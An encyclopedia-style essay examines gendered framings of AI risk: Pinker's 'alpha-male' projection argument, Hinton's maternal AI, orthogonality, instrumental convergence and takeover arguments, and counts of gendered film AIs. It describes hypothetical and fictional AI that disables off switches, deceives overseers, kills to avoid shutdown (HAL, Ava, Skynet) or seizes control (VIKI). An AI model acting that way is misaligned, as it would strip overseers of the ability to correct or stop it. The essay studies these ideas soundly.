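# Gendered framings of AI danger and AI safety

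## What is a gendered framing of AI danger?

A gendered framing of AI danger is a way of describing dangerous or safe artificial intelligence (AI) that relies on ideas about masculinity and femininity. Such framings appear in essays, conference speeches and products. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed stories of machines seizing power as a projection of "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference that companies should give their machines maternal instincts, so that an AI smarter than people would care for them as a mother cares for her baby (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025). In 2024, OpenAI released a female voice for its chatbot ChatGPT that The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway’s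 Utopian Promise* (2026) calls eerily similar to Scarlett Johansson's. Johansson, who had played an endlessly attentive AI in the 2013 film *Her*, had refused to let the company use her own voice.

These cases have little in common apart from gender. Pinker thinks the danger is imaginary, while Hinton thinks it is real and proposes a remedy. A product's voice is not an argument, though it may affect how harmless the product seems. But each can influence how people picture the workings of a machine, so all of them can be judged by whether the framing helps people reason correctly about what a machine would be motivated to do.

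### Gender coding

Gender coding means presenting a thing, trait or attitude as masculine or feminine through voice, body, pronouns, names or associated qualities. For example, a woman's voice codes an assistant as feminine, the word "maternal" codes a set of instincts as feminine, and "alpha-male" codes the wish to rule as masculine. An AI system's persona is the character it presents to users, including its name, voice, manner and apparent gender. An engineer can swap one synthetic voice for another in an afternoon, but listening to the system isn't enough to tell whether the swap changes anything else it does. That has to be tested.

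The gender in a framing is separate from the sex of the speaker. Pinker and Hinton are both men, but Pinker codes the danger as masculine and Hinton codes safety as feminine. A woman could make either argument without changing its merit.

Claims about biological sex are also separate. Pinker makes one when he attributes despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits" that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. Biologists can investigate that claim, and the voice a company gives its software has no bearing on what they find about primates. The difference between biology and framing is easier to miss with the word "maternal". Human mothers' care has a long evolutionary history, which a machine said to have a "maternal instinct" would not share.

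Work is androcentric when it treats men's experience and priorities as the human norm. An engineer who tests cars only with dummies modeled on men's bodies is doing androcentric work, even if she never thinks about men. Androcentrism and gender coding can each occur without the other.

### The case for takeover risk without gender

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. This is an extreme case of loss of control, a broader term that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to advanced systems that operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". People can also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems. Skeptics in this debate doubt that takeover is a serious risk.

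Takeover counts as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People from elsewhere can help rebuild a town after a flood, but an existential catastrophe would leave no unaffected place for help to come from. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that both sides of the debate switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and they propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes permanent collapse of civilization and inescapable dystopias. His broader definition fits takeover better, since machines could rule people without killing them.

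The worry mostly concerns artificial agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) roughly describes these as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. Words like "want" mean no more than that here. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it picks moves that lead to winning, and its opponent can predict its play without assuming it has feelings.

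Alignment is the problem of making sure that such agents have the goals people want them to have. It often goes wrong in small ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system whose trainers wanted it to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to turn the red brick on its end. Alignment is also relative to a particular party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. By that definition, a shopping assistant might be well aligned with the shop but badly aligned with the shopper.

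A very intelligent machine might work out what people meant and still not do it. The usual explanation is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a car's navigation system can find the fastest route to a hospital or a casino equally well, and better maps would not change its destination. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

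Bostrom reaches the thesis by warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that old science fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the artist. So the standard case for worry starts with a warning against projecting human motives, which is the mistake Pinker accuses worried people of making.

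*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis. It calls the familiar story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because the story assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. This may well be relevant to which minds engineers are likely to build, but it is a weaker objection to Bostrom's claim, which is about which minds are possible in principle.

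Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained it in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with the example of a robot instructed only to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it cannot bring the coffee if someone switches it off, so the instruction gives it a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* says this is true even of a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death.

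Russell's remedy also shows how much depends on the design. If the robot's purpose is to serve human values and it is unsure what they are, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something wrong. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

None of this requires a dominance drive, meaning a desire for rank or control over others for its own sake. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which helps people with almost any plan in life, though one would not normally say they have a "drive" to do it.

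The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built these pieces into an argument, which Thorstad sets out in six steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
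5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

No step mentions men, women, aggression or rank. The argument may still fail, of course, and Thorstad thinks that it does. He separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both of these from the claim that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of his own goals, he remarks, and he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar complaint about off switches: from the usefulness of staying in operation to catastrophic resistance to shutdown is a long way, and the argument needs strong extra premises to cover it. The bank example can be turned around, though. It is Thorstad's scruples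 that stop him, and whether machines will have dependable scruples is the alignment problem over again. (Thorstad is fairly hopeful there, since language models already show a good deal of moral understanding.)

Tarsney defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. To make "most goals" precise, he imagines an agent whose goals are set at random, without favoring any outcome in advance. A means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent means. But it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the result is less predictive than it seems. It is most predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

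Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would make loss of control possible, including deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The studies found some evidence for most of the properties, but none resembled real use closely enough to score highly on realism. They covered systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

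### Claims about machines, speakers and society

A gendered framing can include a claim about the machine (what it will want), the speaker (why they believe the machine will want that) or society (whom people listen to and who gets hurt). Many framings include more than one. Pinker is talking about machines when he writes that being smart is different from wanting something, but about technologists when he finds it "telling" that they seldom imagine AI developing along female lines.

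The coffee robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose a survey found that everyone who worries about the robot's off switch is a man who likes war films. That would be good evidence about the speakers. Suppose newspapers also interviewed only these men and ignored the café workers the robot will replace. That would be good evidence about society, and a fair ground for complaint. But an engineer would learn nothing from either finding about whether the robot will block its switch. To find out, she has to examine its objective, its training and the actions open to it, and then test it by reaching for the switch. Her result would not answer the complaint about the newspapers either, because they were wrong to ignore the café workers even if the robot does block the switch.

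Claims about society need their own evidence, which they sometimes lack. Some critics hold that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, partly by feeding hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for that causal link. Investment in generative AI rose steeply, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that it may also explain the growth in worry.

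### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The best-known gendered claim about speakers is the projection argument that people fear AI takeover because they attribute human, especially male, motives to machines. Philosophers would call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unsupported because of how people came to hold it.

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) finds the same two-premise structure in debates about morality, mathematics, color and religion. The explanatory premise is that certain beliefs lack a suitable connection with the facts they are supposed to be about. The epistemic premise is that beliefs without this connection lose their standing, for instance their justification. His example is a reader who trusts a book about events on a distant planet and then learns that its author wrote it as fiction, with no information about any such planet. The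 reader should stop believing the book, but she should not conclude that its contents are false, because the author may have guessed right by luck.

Drawing that further conclusion is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by an origin that has no bearing on its truth. Klement (2002) writes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, a man or a woman. Even a bad method is weak evidence that a belief is false, since a magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. To show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false, a critic needs what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. So anyone who argues "mostly men believe this,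 therefore it is false" would have to show that men's beliefs on the subject are usually wrong, not just that men are biased.

But a belief's origins do sometimes matter. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares two cases in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany passed an early public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used this against similar bans elsewhere. The history was irrelevant, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. But suppose a friend insists that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions. The suspicion could still be true, but you would rightly stop taking it seriously, because he has no evidence beyond his own conviction and you now know where that comes from.

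Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, allow for the same difference, since a person whose original grounds for a belief have collapsed may keep it if she has other good ones. They also address a mistake that careless debunkers can make, which is to dismiss a belief about the future because the future event did not cause it. A future takeover cannot have caused anyone's present fear of it, just as tomorrow's sunrise cannot have caused anyone to expect it. Expecting the sunrise is still reasonable because past sunrises support the expectation. The test is whether the facts that led someone to a prediction also support it.

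Defenders of the projection argument therefore have to show, with evidence about actual people, that projection produces the fear. They also have to show that the fear lacks adequate support from elsewhere, which means answering the six-step argument. Anyone can examine that argument without knowing who wrote it. If a step is weak, a critic can attack it directly, as Thorstad does, without appealing to the author's psychology.

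Debunking is more effective against the parts of the case that rest on judgment, such as how likely a misaligned system is to go as far as disempowering everyone. No proof or experiment settles this, so people rely on their sense of what is plausible. If someone's sense of plausibility comes from a lifetime of seeing rivals everywhere, that is a reason to give it less weight. The same applies to a skeptic's confidence that engineers will fix every fault in time, if that confidence turns out to be wishful thinking.

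Projection need not be specific to men, either. Boudry describes research on religion which suggests that human minds over-detect agents, because mistaking rustling leaves for an enemy did our ancestors less harm than failing to notice a real one. A skeptic could base a debunking argument about AI on that tendency alone, and it would apply to both women and men.

### Turing, Haraway and Adam

Gender entered the theory of machine intelligence near its beginning. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. The first version of the game is played by three people. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. In Turing's example,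 the man claims that his hair is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's part.

Later versions of the test mostly dropped the man and the woman, and the judge only had to tell a machine from a human. Scholars still disagree about whether Turing meant the machine to imitate a woman or a person of either sex. On either reading, players can perform gender in text, without the body that usually goes with it. Passing for a woman would show the interrogator what a machine can write, but not what goals it might pursue.

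Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) came out of socialist feminism. According to The Yale Review, American feminists of the time tended to see technology as a tool of patriarchal oppression and to link women with nature. Haraway instead proposed the cyborg, a creature part human and part machine, without gender or parents, and wrote that she "would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". She used it to break down the oppositions between human and machine and between nature and culture. The cyborg was a political myth drawn largely from science fiction, and she did not mean it as a forecast of how machines would behave. Hinton's AI mothers, proposed forty years later, are somewhat closer to the goddess than to the cyborg.

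In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam examined AI software itself and asked whose knowledge researchers had put into it. One of her examples was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as a vast store of formal statements. Its builders wanted to capture what everybody knows. Adam argued that "everybody" looked a lot like an educated, professional man, and that the project favored knowledge that can be stated in sentences over the practical and bodily skill involved in, say, looking after a child. In the terms above, she charged AI research with being androcentric, without supposing that the machines had a gender or wanted anything.

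## Are the dangerous machines of fiction male or female?

Most machines in films have a gender, and the dangerous ones can be male or female. Male AI characters outnumber female ones on screen by about two to one and make up an even larger share of the worst villains, but destructive artificial women have appeared in films since 1927. Male machines typically kill people directly, through superior strength or control of something important, while artificial women are typically dangerous because a man trusts them.

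### HAL and the Terminator

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He talks to the crew in a man's soft, calm voice. After he reports a fault that seems not to exist, two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips through the window. He then kills one of them outside the ship, turns off life support for the hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other astronaut, David Bowman, back in. He tells Bowman that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it".

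The film leaves HAL's motives open. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, he has orders to report information accurately and to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two men, and he reasons that he will not have to lie to them if they are dead. He does not want to rule anyone in either version. Much like Russell's coffee robot, he has a job he cannot finish if somebody switches him off.

HAL was given a male voice only late in the film's development. The writers called the computer Socrates in early drafts, then renamed it Athena and gave it a female personality. Like HAL, Athena puts the mission ahead of the crew. She refuses to let Bowman leave the ship, citing a directive against leaving her unattended, and when an astronaut dies she announces that it will be necessary to replace him with a spare unit. During rehearsals Kubrick was still looking for an androgynous voice, and the actress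 Stefanie Powers read the part. He eventually chose Douglas Rain, whose accent he found suitably bland.

The machine in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) has a metal skeleton under the flesh of a very large man, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Skynet, a military computer network, has sent it back from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance. It finds the Sarah Connors in the telephone book and starts shooting them. It attacks a police station to reach its target, but shows no hatred of the women it shoots and no interest in power.

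In the 1991 sequel, the resistance has captured a machine of the same model, played by the same actor, and reprogrammed it to protect Sarah's son. Its strength and masculine body are unchanged and only its goal is different, so the two films together illustrate the orthogonality thesis well. In the third film (2003), Skynet's assassin is the T-X, which looks like a woman and has much the same job as the original.

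### Maria and Ava

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), Maria is a saintly figure among the workers who live beneath a rich city. As *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* recounts, the inventor Rotwang builds a robot that looks just like her to sow chaos. The robot urges the workers to wreck the machinery their homes depend on. When they do, their homes flood, and a crowd later burns the robot at the stake. She seems to have no plans of her own. By the definition of alignment given earlier, she is rather well aligned with Rotwang, and the harm comes from what he wants and from the workers trusting her because she looks like Maria.

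In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava plans her escape from Nathan, the head of a search engine company, who keeps her locked in his remote house. Nathan invites an employee, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava flirts with Caleb, warns him against Nathan, and persuades him to tamper with the locks. Then she and another robot, Kyoko, stab Nathan, and Ava walks out, leaving Caleb trapped inside.

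Ava's goal is fairly modest. She tells Caleb that if she could go anywhere, she would go to a busy city intersection to watch people, and the film ends with her at one. But Nathan intends to replace her with a newer model, so she can get there only by escaping, and she deceives Caleb to escape. Her femininity helps her deceive him, and Nathan all but admits that he based her face on Caleb's taste in pornography.

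*Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* (2024) classes Maria and Ava as femmes fatales, artificial women who use exaggerated femininity to attract men and hide how deadly they are. It adds that films often portray male AI killers as active attackers and female ones as less aggressive. This pattern fits the Terminator and Ava, but the article draws it from a handful of well-known films, and it fits HAL badly. He spies on the crew, conceals what he knows, and kills most of his victims in their sleep. Apart from their voices and bodies, HAL and Ava have nearly the same story. Each learns that someone means to switch it off, hides its intentions, and kills the people in its way.

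Critics also disagree about whether Ava is a villain. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a scoping review, describes scholars who see her as one of several "feminist robots", which begin as a man's fantasy of the ideal woman and end by leaving or killing him. Whether she deserves to escape is a serious moral question in the film, but viewers who disagree about it should still make the same prediction about how she would treat another jailer.

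### Noessel's count of 327 screen AIs

Four famous characters could easily be unrepresentative. On his blog Sci-fi Interfaces (2019), Chris Noessel catalogued 327 AI characters in film and television, from *Metropolis* to *Upgrade* (2018). He was prompted by a Twitter thread in which Kathy Baxter remarked that most fictional AIs are male and that the female ones are often subservient or sexualized. He included only characters whose intelligence does not run on a biological brain, which admits the robot wives in the 1975 film of *The Stepford Wives* but excludes those in the 2004 remake, who keep their human brains. For each character, Noessel recorded gender, type of body, intelligence, obedience, the gender of any master, how good or evil the character is, and whether the plot depends on its gender.

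Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* series reports that roughly 53 percent of AI characters are male, 27 percent female and 20 percent other. The imbalance between males and females is larger among characters with fewer physical signs of gender. The sexes are nearly equal among characters with sexual or reproductive capacities. Males outnumber females two to one among those with only a gendered body, and five to one among those gendered only by voice or pronoun, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

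Noessel wondered whether the supply of voice actors could explain this, but a casting site he searched listed fewer than two men for every woman. He concludes that writers treat male as the default and make a machine female when the story gives them a reason, such as a love affair. His figures on plot relevance support this, though the difference is only a few percentage points. If he is right, many machines are male because their writers were androcentric, not because the writers connected masculinity with danger.

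To compare gender with other traits, Noessel calculated how many characters would have each combination if the traits were unrelated. In his example, 7 percent of the characters are very good and 10 percent are biologically female, so 0.7 percent, or about 2.3 of the 327, should be both. He subtracted this expected number from the actual one and gave the difference as a percentage of all characters. A gap of 3.5 points, which is large for his charts, is about 11 characters.

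Male AIs were more common than expected at both ends of the moral scale, very good and very evil. Female AIs were closer to neutral, and those with female bodies tended to be somewhat evil but not very evil. *Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* similarly describes male machines as either gentle, like the robot butler in *Bicentennial Man*, or lethal, like the Terminator.

One of Noessel's rules may have produced part of this result. Sci-fi Interfaces explains that a character who must obey someone else can score no worse than somewhat evil. Taken strictly, this would keep the original Terminator out of the worst category because it is following Skynet's orders. Characters with free will are disproportionately male, by 3.5 points, so male characters had somewhat more opportunity to be rated very evil.

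Baxter's suspicion about subservience did not hold up in the Sci-fi Interfaces analysis. Female AIs were slightly overrepresented among free-willed characters, by about two, and underrepresented by about four among those that only follow orders. Noessel had expected the opposite, and he suggests that subservient women may simply be more memorable. But he measured whether a character has to obey, not how deferential it sounds, so an assistant with free will and a soothing, eager manner counts as free. He also found that female AIs with a master are more likely to have a male one, though the whole set contains only five female masters.

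Noessel categorized the characters himself. He calls his scale of goodness "wholly subjective" and warns that his feminist politics may have colored his coding. He mostly avoided comedies that keep breaking the fourth wall, and he watched only works in English or with English dubbing or subtitles, which includes some Japanese animation but excludes untranslated films. He concluded from chi-square tests, which check whether a pattern is stronger than chance would normally produce, that his correlations could not all be noise. The tests don't show whether another viewer would have sorted the characters differently. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, had expert critics and writers help analyze 115 fictional AI systems, which offers some protection against one person's blind spots.

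Noessel's method also gives every character equal weight, so a talking vending machine from the comedy *Red Dwarf* counts as much as HAL. His handling of Skynet, probably the best-known AI takeover in cinema, matters more. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. It has no gender in the first three films. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009) it appears to a man named Marcus with a woman's face, because it calculates that hers is the easiest for him to process, and it offers to change to someone else's. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015) it occupies a man's body. Noessel puts it with the genderfluid characters, who he says change gender mostly to deceive. His male villains therefore don't include Skynet, although the killer it sends in the first film looks very masculine.

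A commanding machine can be female, too. Noessel lists eight bodiless AIs with female voices and only one with a male voice, JARVIS from the *Iron Man* films. (HAL evidently went into another category, perhaps because the ship serves as his body.) Most of the eight are harmless, but one is VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), who decides that humans are too self-destructive to be left in charge and orders an army of robots to take over for humanity's own good.

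### Men who make life without women

The makers of these machines are much more consistently male than the machines themselves. For *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) searched 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films and found AI in 142, released between 1920 and 2020, and AI researchers or makers in 86. Of the 116 makers, 107 were male: 88 men, ten male non-humans (robots, aliens, animals or AIs), and nine companies run by men. The other nine were seven women, a female alien, and a company run by a female emoji. The earliest of these nine is Frau Farbissina, who invented the Fembots in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*.

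Women are nine of the 116 AI makers in the films, or 8 percent, compared with about 22 percent of real AI professionals. Five of these women are the employee, wife or daughter of a more important man, and four sacrifice themselves or die for the sake of the plot. Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the makers as geniuses, of whom 37 were male.

In 19 of the 86 films, a male creator builds a human-like AI to satisfy a wish of his own. He wants to replace a person he has lost (nine cases), have an ideal lover (five) or copy himself (six), and the categories evidently overlap. Cave and colleagues connect this with "womb envy", the idea that men, who cannot bear children, make life in the laboratory instead. They cite the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 survey of AI research. The story is much older than film. In Ovid, the sculptor Pygmalion, disappointed in real women, carves an ivory one,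 which comes to life. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a man makes a living being without any woman's help, and it turns on him.

The reason for the story's popularity is harder to establish. *Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* proposes a Freudian explanation, in which building women relieves men's castration anxiety, but it is difficult to imagine a film that would count as evidence against this. A simpler possibility is that men tell stories about men. Cave and colleagues found that only two of the 142 films had a female director, and both also had a male director. That fits the simpler explanation but leaves too few films by women to compare with those by men.

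When this trope includes a dangerous machine, the danger often begins with its maker. Nathan builds women he can use and discard, and Ava's violence is hard to separate from what he does to her. In *Transcendence* (2014), the scientist Evelyn Caster loads her dying husband's mind into a computer, where he becomes a dictator, and she gives her life to shut him down. This machine has a man's motives because it began as a copy of a man. Real AI systems normally acquire whatever goals they have through training rather than from a copied mind, though language models train on a great deal of human fiction.

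### How artificial women prove that they have minds

Molina García, Franco and Tajahuerce Ángel (2024), in *Artificial women in science fiction film*, studied how films treat the women these men build. They used a keyword list on the film database IMDb to select 83 characters in 62 films. They judged 70 percent to be hypersexualized, on evidence such as tight clothing and close-ups of lips and legs, and 86 percent to be attractive. Almost a third were objects of desire and about a fifth were villains. The most common aims involved murder, followed closely by servitude, but the article gives no exact figure for either because it groups 78 percent of all aims as "other".

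Of the characters, 71 percent suffered physical violence, which often killed them. The article observes that some of the women become violent only after men abuse them. It includes no male characters for comparison, so the 71 percent figure cannot show that artificial women suffer more violence than artificial men. Robots of every kind suffer violence in science fiction films, and Schwarzenegger's Terminators end up in a hydraulic press and a vat of molten steel.

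Only 8 percent of the characters had children, and most of those children came from the character's earlier life as a human. Machine mothers of the kind Hinton recommends are rare in this sample.

Jones (2025), in *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema*, studies 80 British and American films and compares male and female machines. She opens with *Ex Machina* and *Chappie* (2015), both about a conscious machine fighting to stay alive. Chappie is a police robot who has a male voice and a roughly human shape but is clearly a machine. He learns like a child, from an engineer who tells him never to hurt people and from criminals who trick him into killing, and he proves that he has a mind by thinking and making choices. The humans regard him as a marvel and a threat. In *Ex Machina*, nobody raises or teaches Ava. She has to convince two men that she is conscious, and she survives by appealing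 to one of them sexually and then manipulating him.

Jones argues that this is typical, and that films make gender the defining feature of female robots but not of male ones. She uses the abbreviation LAPORTS for stories in which love proves sentience or leads to it. The comparison between Chappie and Ava is suggestive, but they differ in more than gender. Ava can pass for human and Chappie cannot, so Caleb could hardly have fallen for him in the same way. In Noessel's data, too, female AIs are more likely than male ones to look fully human. The contrast that Jones describes may therefore come partly from the bodies that filmmakers give to male and female robots, which is itself a choice about gender.

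Early artificial women who rebel are usually destroyed. In the British comedy *The Perfect Woman* (1949), for example, an inventor's ideal robot woman hears the word "love", starts flailing, and explodes. Jones finds that the closer a film is to 2023, the more likely the rebel is to survive and to have the audience's sympathy. Noessel's data stop in 2018 and those of Cave and colleagues in 2020, so neither covers *M3GAN* (2022), in which a female roboticist builds a doll to protect her orphaned niece and the doll starts killing people it considers a threat to her. The older patterns gave no reason to expect this combination of a female maker, a female killer and a protective motive.

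### From characters to audiences

The counts are good evidence about the people who make films. Among machines whose gender is marked only by a voice or a pronoun, the five-to-one ratio is hard to explain without some habit of treating male as normal. But the counts are not evidence about real machines. Screenwriters choose a character's gender and motives together, so any link between male voices and extreme villainy on screen is their doing, whereas engineers can choose a voice and an objective separately. The closest these films come to changing one without the other is the replacement of Athena by HAL.

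Writers also favor machines that create drama. The conflict in *2001*, for example, depends on the computer resisting disconnection. Even so, Noessel found a roughly even division between good, evil and neutral AIs, so moviegoers have plenty of friendly machines to remember.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts named science fiction as the strongest influence on how the public sees AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, then HAL, then other films including *Ex Machina*. If these experts are right about which films matter, the public's picture of dangerous AI is more masculine than Noessel's overall ratio suggests. But the interviews recorded what experts believe about the public, and did not measure whether watching *The Terminator* makes anyone more worried about AI takeover or whether a female Terminator would have had a different effect.

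There is somewhat more evidence that fictional characters influence careers. Cave and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 percent of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. This is still weak evidence that Scully influenced their careers, since women already drawn to science would have had more reason to like her. To show that films change beliefs about AI risk, researchers would need to randomly assign people to watch different films and ask about their expectations before, right after, and some months later. To isolate the effect of gender, they could show two groups the same scenes from *2001* and give HAL a woman's voice for one of them.

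## Is the fear of AI takeover a projection of male psychology?

The projection argument is right that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to rule. But theorists who take takeover seriously, such as Bostrom, agree, and the point counts against them only if they have no other grounds for worry. The argument's claims about men are weaker. Researchers disagree about how much testosterone shapes human aggression, and the best-known versions of the argument include no evidence that people who worry about takeover are projecting.

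### Versions of the argument

Pinker made the argument in 2015, in response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He asked why an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards. Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributed the goals of human tyrants to natural selection, which machines have not gone through. He therefore raised the possibility that AI will "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate civilization.

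Pinker's other versions of the argument don't always mention gender. Speaking to Big Think, he blamed the fear on the myths of Prometheus and Pandora as well as on alpha males. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he scoffed at the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination". But in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he traces the desire to dominate to "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate", without mentioning males, and the reasoning works just as well. Other skeptics liked the gendered wording, though. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Shermer repeated it and called development along female lines "equally possible", although Pinker had not said how likely it was.

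In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a more biological version of the argument. They say people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They argue that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for it.

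Whereas Pinker, Zador and LeCun describe a mistake that anyone could make, Kielos-Marçal (2024) accuses particular men in *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*, an essay for the New Statesman. When Elon Musk talks about his fear of AI, she writes, "he is talking about himself". She argues that billionaires like him assume a superintelligent machine would conquer everything around it because that is what they would do in its place. Four months earlier, the same magazine had published Rudra's *Why men are so scared of robots?* (2023), which suggested a different male motive: Musk and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had waited all their lives to confront a threat like AI. Such a wish to play the hero would not require a man to attribute his own motives to the machine.

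In another variant, machines learn their motives from men. DAME's *The Well Actually* (2023) complains that people brood over imagined robots that learned from "men who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry". This sounds like Kielos-Marçal's point, but it has the opposite implication for safety. If machines learn a lust for power from their makers, they actually have it, and the fear is accurate rather than a mere projection.

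LeCun has since stopped talking about hormones. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also said that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" when they work in AI laboratories. This claim is about their psychology but has nothing to do with their sex.

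### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it does not supply the goals.
2. What people fear in a machine is a desire to dominate.
3. In humans, this desire comes from an evolved psychology that is mainly male.
4. Machines did not evolve, so they will lack the desire unless somebody builds it in.
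5. People expect machines to have it anyway because they project male psychology onto them.
6. People have no better reason to expect a takeover.
7. The fear of takeover is therefore unsupported.

Replacing "male" with "human" in this argument and deleting "that is mainly male" leaves the conclusion equally well supported. The gendered wording matters only if it is accurate and explains something that "human" would not, such as why some people worry about AI takeover and others don't.

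A critic can reject the claim that fear of AI takeover is a projection of male psychology without disputing the biology. The critic can argue that an AI need not desire domination, because it might take control only as a means to some other goal, as instrumental convergence suggests. Commenters on Pinker's debate with Aaronson objected that Pinker had overlooked this possibility.

### Intelligence without goals

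Pinker's claim that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom illustrates with an intelligent machine that counts grains of sand. Pinker finds the claim reassuring because he is thinking of conquest, a goal that intelligence alone does not give a machine. But intelligence does not give a machine concern for human life either, so an engineer who knows only that a machine is very intelligent has no more reason to expect kindness than cruelty.

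If goals are extraneous to intelligence, the remark about female lines has a problem, because a machine will not "naturally" develop along the lines of either sex. Expecting women's supposed gentleness from a machine also reads a human trait into it. The remark works better as an example than as a forecast. Plenty of highly intelligent women, like plenty of highly intelligent men, have no desire to dominate anybody, so intelligence cannot require such a desire. This refutes the idea that every sufficiently intelligent computer must become a tyrant, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that idea.

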